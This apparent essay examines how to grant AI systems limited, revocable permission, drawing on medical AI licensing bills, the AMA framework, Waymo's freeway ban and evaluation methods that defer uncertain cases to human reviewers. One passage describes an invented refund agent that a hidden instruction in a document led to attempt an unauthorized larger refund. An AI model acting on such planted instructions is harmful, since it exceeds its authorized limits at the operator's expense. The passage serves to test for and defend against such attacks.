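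The review of 250 cases provides useful but limited evidence. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a mistake show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1.2%. At a rate just below that, 10,000 further renewals could contain more than 100 mistakes. In Doctronic's own earlier evidence, its treatment plans agreed with doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug. In July, the Associated Press reported that doctors were wary of the programme.

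A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would give much wider permission. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1 of the bill, the AI Clinical Services Act, which the institute published in September. A state would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a human supervising each case. New companies would get a provisional licence for two years and a full one when their performance matched that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Earlier versions failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa.

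The provisional licence is a stage that limits how long the company may practise before a further check, but it doesn't limit which tasks the AI may do. The performance standard could also hide uneven results. If nurses got 90% of all triage cases right, a state that compared averages would give B a full licence despite its weakness on feverish infants.

The bill also gives the state 90 days to decide on an application. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets its provisional licence by swearing that it qualifies. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it means that AI systems a busy authority has not had time to examine receive the least scrutiny. Any rule that materially restricted what an AI provider may do would also need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor, so a state might find it hard to narrow a licence after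 discovering a weakness.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, published a framework in October. In *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, Vaidya (2026) reports that the framework includes four questions about which tasks AI should perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. Its main principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. In *AMA*, Bruce (2026) describes the four questions as a guide to liability and licensure. A footnote defines licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA would license a function, whereas Cicero would license a provider.

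Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, and some in the association want firmer limits. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called for model laws against independent licences for AI "providers". In June, the AMA adopted policies that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In November, it announced a further policy in the article *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The October framework is consistent with these policies only if authority over a defined function does not amount to independent practice, and that boundary will be hard to draw for tasks such as routine refills.

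Still, the AMA's definition suits software better than a general licence does. A medical board can reasonably expect a doctor who passes a broad examination to recognize an unfamiliar case and ask for help, but it has much less reason to expect this of B.

In the UK, recommendations for regulating medical AI have drawn comparisons with the rules for learner drivers. The comparison suits supervision, because a new system can work under a clinician's eye before it works alone. But it doesn't hold when a doctor reviews a prescription only after the patient has taken the drug, because a driving instructor has a second brake pedal and can intervene in time.

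### Waymo and the freeways

Driverless cars show how an authority can withdraw part of a permission. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, even though Waymo's own analysis found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country too, according to Fortune. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

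The two facts are compatible. The 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driving, most of it in cities, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations on fast roads. California could also act on plainly dangerous behaviour without waiting for crash statistics, which would have taken a long time to accumulate on freeways alone.

Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers. At 50 million miles a quarter, stopping the whole service would have led to roughly 155 more injury crashes in three months if people had driven all those miles instead. This estimate depends on Waymo's comparison with human drivers, but even if the true benefit were half as large, a complete ban would be hard to justify on this evidence.

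The freeway ban is still a rough limit, because construction crews also close city streets and most freeway miles have no closures. A rule about construction zones would match the fault more closely, but it would work only if the cars could reliably tell when they were approaching one. They probably could not, since they had driven into them. A freeway ban is easier to enforce because a map shows where freeways are.

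### Two thresholds with a zone between them

A hospital or company can also build limited permission into its test. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, a proposed method for evaluating AI in companies, set two thresholds for each measure before anyone sees the results. The outer threshold is the lowest acceptable performance, and the inner one is good enough for wide use without extra controls. The rule then has three outcomes:

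- If the system misses the outer threshold on any measure, the company rejects it.
- If it meets the inner threshold on every measure, the company can use it widely.
- Otherwise, the company may use it with closer review or a narrower scope, and must set a date for reaching the inner threshold.

The rule uses the cautious end of the confidence interval instead of the score. If the interval spans both thresholds, the company should test more cases before deciding. To distinguish thresholds of 80% and 85%, for example, it would need about 200 cases.

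A bank tried the thresholds on AI systems that draft credit memos. One measure was the share of the bank's policy requirements that a checking step identified, with an outer threshold of 75% and an inner one of 80%. A system using Llama 4 scored 95%, while one using Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80% and fell in the conditional zone because the rule required more than 80%. Yet the Gemini system's rate of unsupported statements was half that of the Llama system, 1.6% compared with 3.2%.

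The bank did not record how many items it tested. If it tested 100, a score of 80% would have an interval from about 71% to 87%, and the correct response would be to test more. Ali and colleagues make the same point about the missing intervals, and they present the trial as evidence that people can use the method, not that its decisions are right.

The result for B depends on what the hospital treats as one use. Suppose it sets the thresholds at 80% and 97% for every case type and has tested enough cases to ignore sampling error. If triage is a single use, the rule rejects B because of the tenth type and puts A in the conditional zone. If each case type is a separate use, B can handle nine types without extra controls but is rejected for the tenth, while A is conditional for all ten. Having three outcomes helps by making results near a threshold less abrupt, but the hospital must still choose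 how to group cases.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

READY, the framework by Chatrath and colleagues, evaluates the software together with the people who check it. The system states its confidence in each answer, and answers below a chosen level go to a reviewer. If c is the share of cases the system keeps, a is its accuracy on those cases and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, the combined accuracy is

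R = ca + (1 − c)h.

If nurses handle the tenth type and B handles the other nine, this gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 97.6%, or the 24 mistakes per 1,000 given earlier.

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They used half the cases to choose each system's confidence level, then tested that level, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the cautious estimate of R on the new cases met the target. This prevents a developer from choosing the level that happens to look best on the test.

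The systems could answer yes or no, or report that the record lacked data or that the case was medically ambiguous. Their accuracy varied much more than their confidence.

| The system's answer | Share correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 86% | 89% |
| No | 66% | 89% |
| Not enough data | 54% | 84% |
| Medically ambiguous | 34% | 80% |

A hospital that took the stated confidence literally would badly overestimate the accuracy of the last kind of answer. Confidence was still of some use for ranking answers, because within each kind it was on average slightly higher when the answer was right. But accurate systems were no better at this ranking than inaccurate ones, so a hospital can't infer from a high score that a system will ask for help when it should.

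The amount of review can also jump when the target rises slightly.

| Target for combined accuracy | Cases reviewed with Claude Opus 5 | Cases reviewed with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.8% | 33.6% |
| 76% | 22.4% | 100% |
| 80% | 37.9% | 100% |

For a clinic with 1,000 cases a month, raising the target for Claude Opus 5 from 71% to 76% would increase the reviewers' work from eight cases to 224. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, so the clinic could send more cases to reviewers only in large blocks. At 76%, it would have to send them every case, which amounts to not using the system. Newer models have since replaced both, but any system that reports only a few confidence levels will cause the same difficulty.

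The study's main weakness is that nobody measured the reviewers' accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues assumed it was 90%. If it is 80% instead, the average share of cases needing review across all systems and targets rises from 53% to 76%. The researchers also calculated how accurate reviewers must be for each system to qualify at the 76% target, which is 69% for Claude Opus 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital can compare its own staff's accuracy with the figure for a system before buying it.

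A system can also reach a correct answer through bad procedure. The system made a serious procedural error in 22% of runs, including some where its final answer was right. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70%.

### More outcomes than approve or reject

In R-BED, Srivastava replaces approval and rejection with five outcomes. An authority can deploy a system, restrict it, refer the decision to a higher authority, require a repair and a new test, or stop the system. A named person must grant permission to deploy a system or to operate it with restrictions, and the permission must have an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it.

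An invented customer-service agent illustrates the process. The agent may pay refunds up to a limit, but in three of 20 tests a hidden instruction in a document led it to attempt a larger one. None of 25 forced attempts went through. With so few attempts, however, the true success rate could be as high as 13.7% on a two-sided 95% interval. The authority had set a maximum of 10%, so the agent stays in a test environment.

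The company then adds a check on its own server, which the agent cannot bypass, and an independent team makes 60 further attempts. None succeeds, so the upper limit falls to 6%. The authority allows a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, but not full use, because unauthorized refunds are absolutely prohibited and there is no evidence yet from real operation.

Srivastava adds that a limit such as 5% of requests reduces only the number of people exposed. If a hospital used B to triage one patient in 20, chosen at random, each feverish infant among them would still face a 41% chance of a mistake. A check of age and temperature that blocks B from answering about infants would remove that danger. Restrictions in R-BED must therefore include a tested safeguard outside the model whenever an unresolved fault could cause serious harm.

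R-BED also links each piece of evidence to the parts of the system it depends on. A major change to the model would invalidate the evidence about refunds, but a small edit to its instructions would not. This requires less testing than repeating the full test after every update, but many small edits could add up to a large change, which the method does not yet account for.

### Drift, inattention and slow withdrawal

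Limiting permission by task requires more decisions and more testing. A hospital that considers three actions for each of ten case types must make 30 decisions. Showing that each combination fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases would take about 90,000 tests in total, all without a failure. The hospital could reasonably accept weak evidence for low-risk combinations and require strong evidence for a few dangerous ones.

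People may also use a system outside its permitted scope. US regulators approve each drug for stated conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others. Radley et al. (2006) estimated that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, and that most of those had little or no scientific support. Software can enforce its limits better than a drug label can, because it can reject queries about patients under one year old. But a nurse might enter a different age to get an answer, and the hospital would not find out unless it compared B's cases with its patient records.

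Reviewers may stop checking carefully, particularly when the system is usually right. Wolfe et al. (2005) asked people to search images for a target, much as airport staff look for weapons. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Dratsch et al. (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

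This can cancel out an improvement in the software. Ali and colleagues estimate the errors that remain after review as

remaining error rate = system's error rate × (1 − catch rate),

where the catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice. If a system makes unsupported statements at a rate of 1.6% and reviewers catch 70% of them, 0.48% remain. If a better system halves the rate to 0.8% but reviewers relax and catch only 40%, 0.48% still remain. Ali and colleagues suspect that catch rates for well-written drafts are below 70% and fall as the drafts improve, although they have not tested this. Both they and Srivastava recommend planting known errors to measure what reviewers catch. A hospital that relies on nurses to check B should do this regularly, because a catch rate from the first month may be much too high by the end of the year.

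Harm can continue for a long time before anybody withdraws permission. The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch began operating in Dallas in 2011. He injured most of his 38 patients, and two died. One hospital let him resign, and others then allowed him to operate. The Texas Medical Board suspended his licence only in June 2013. Because each hospital gave permission separately, his departure from the first protected only that hospital's later patients. Hospitals that restrict a piece of software therefore need to tell each other and the regulator.

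Regulators can act faster against a single company, but software is also used to treat more people. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits 22 days later. If 200 hospitals each used B for 100 patients a day, and an update made it wrong about an additional 1% of them, it would make 200 more mistakes a day, or 4,400 over the same 22 days.

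Expiry dates alone would not prevent this. R-BED suggests that permission for the most dangerous uses last at most 90 days, but the same fault would cause 18,000 mistakes in that time. A hospital also needs a rule, set in advance, for when to switch the software off, and someone on duty who is allowed to do it. Expiry dates are still useful because permission ends if an authority does nothing, whereas under the Cicero Institute's bill an application that the state has not examined becomes a licence.
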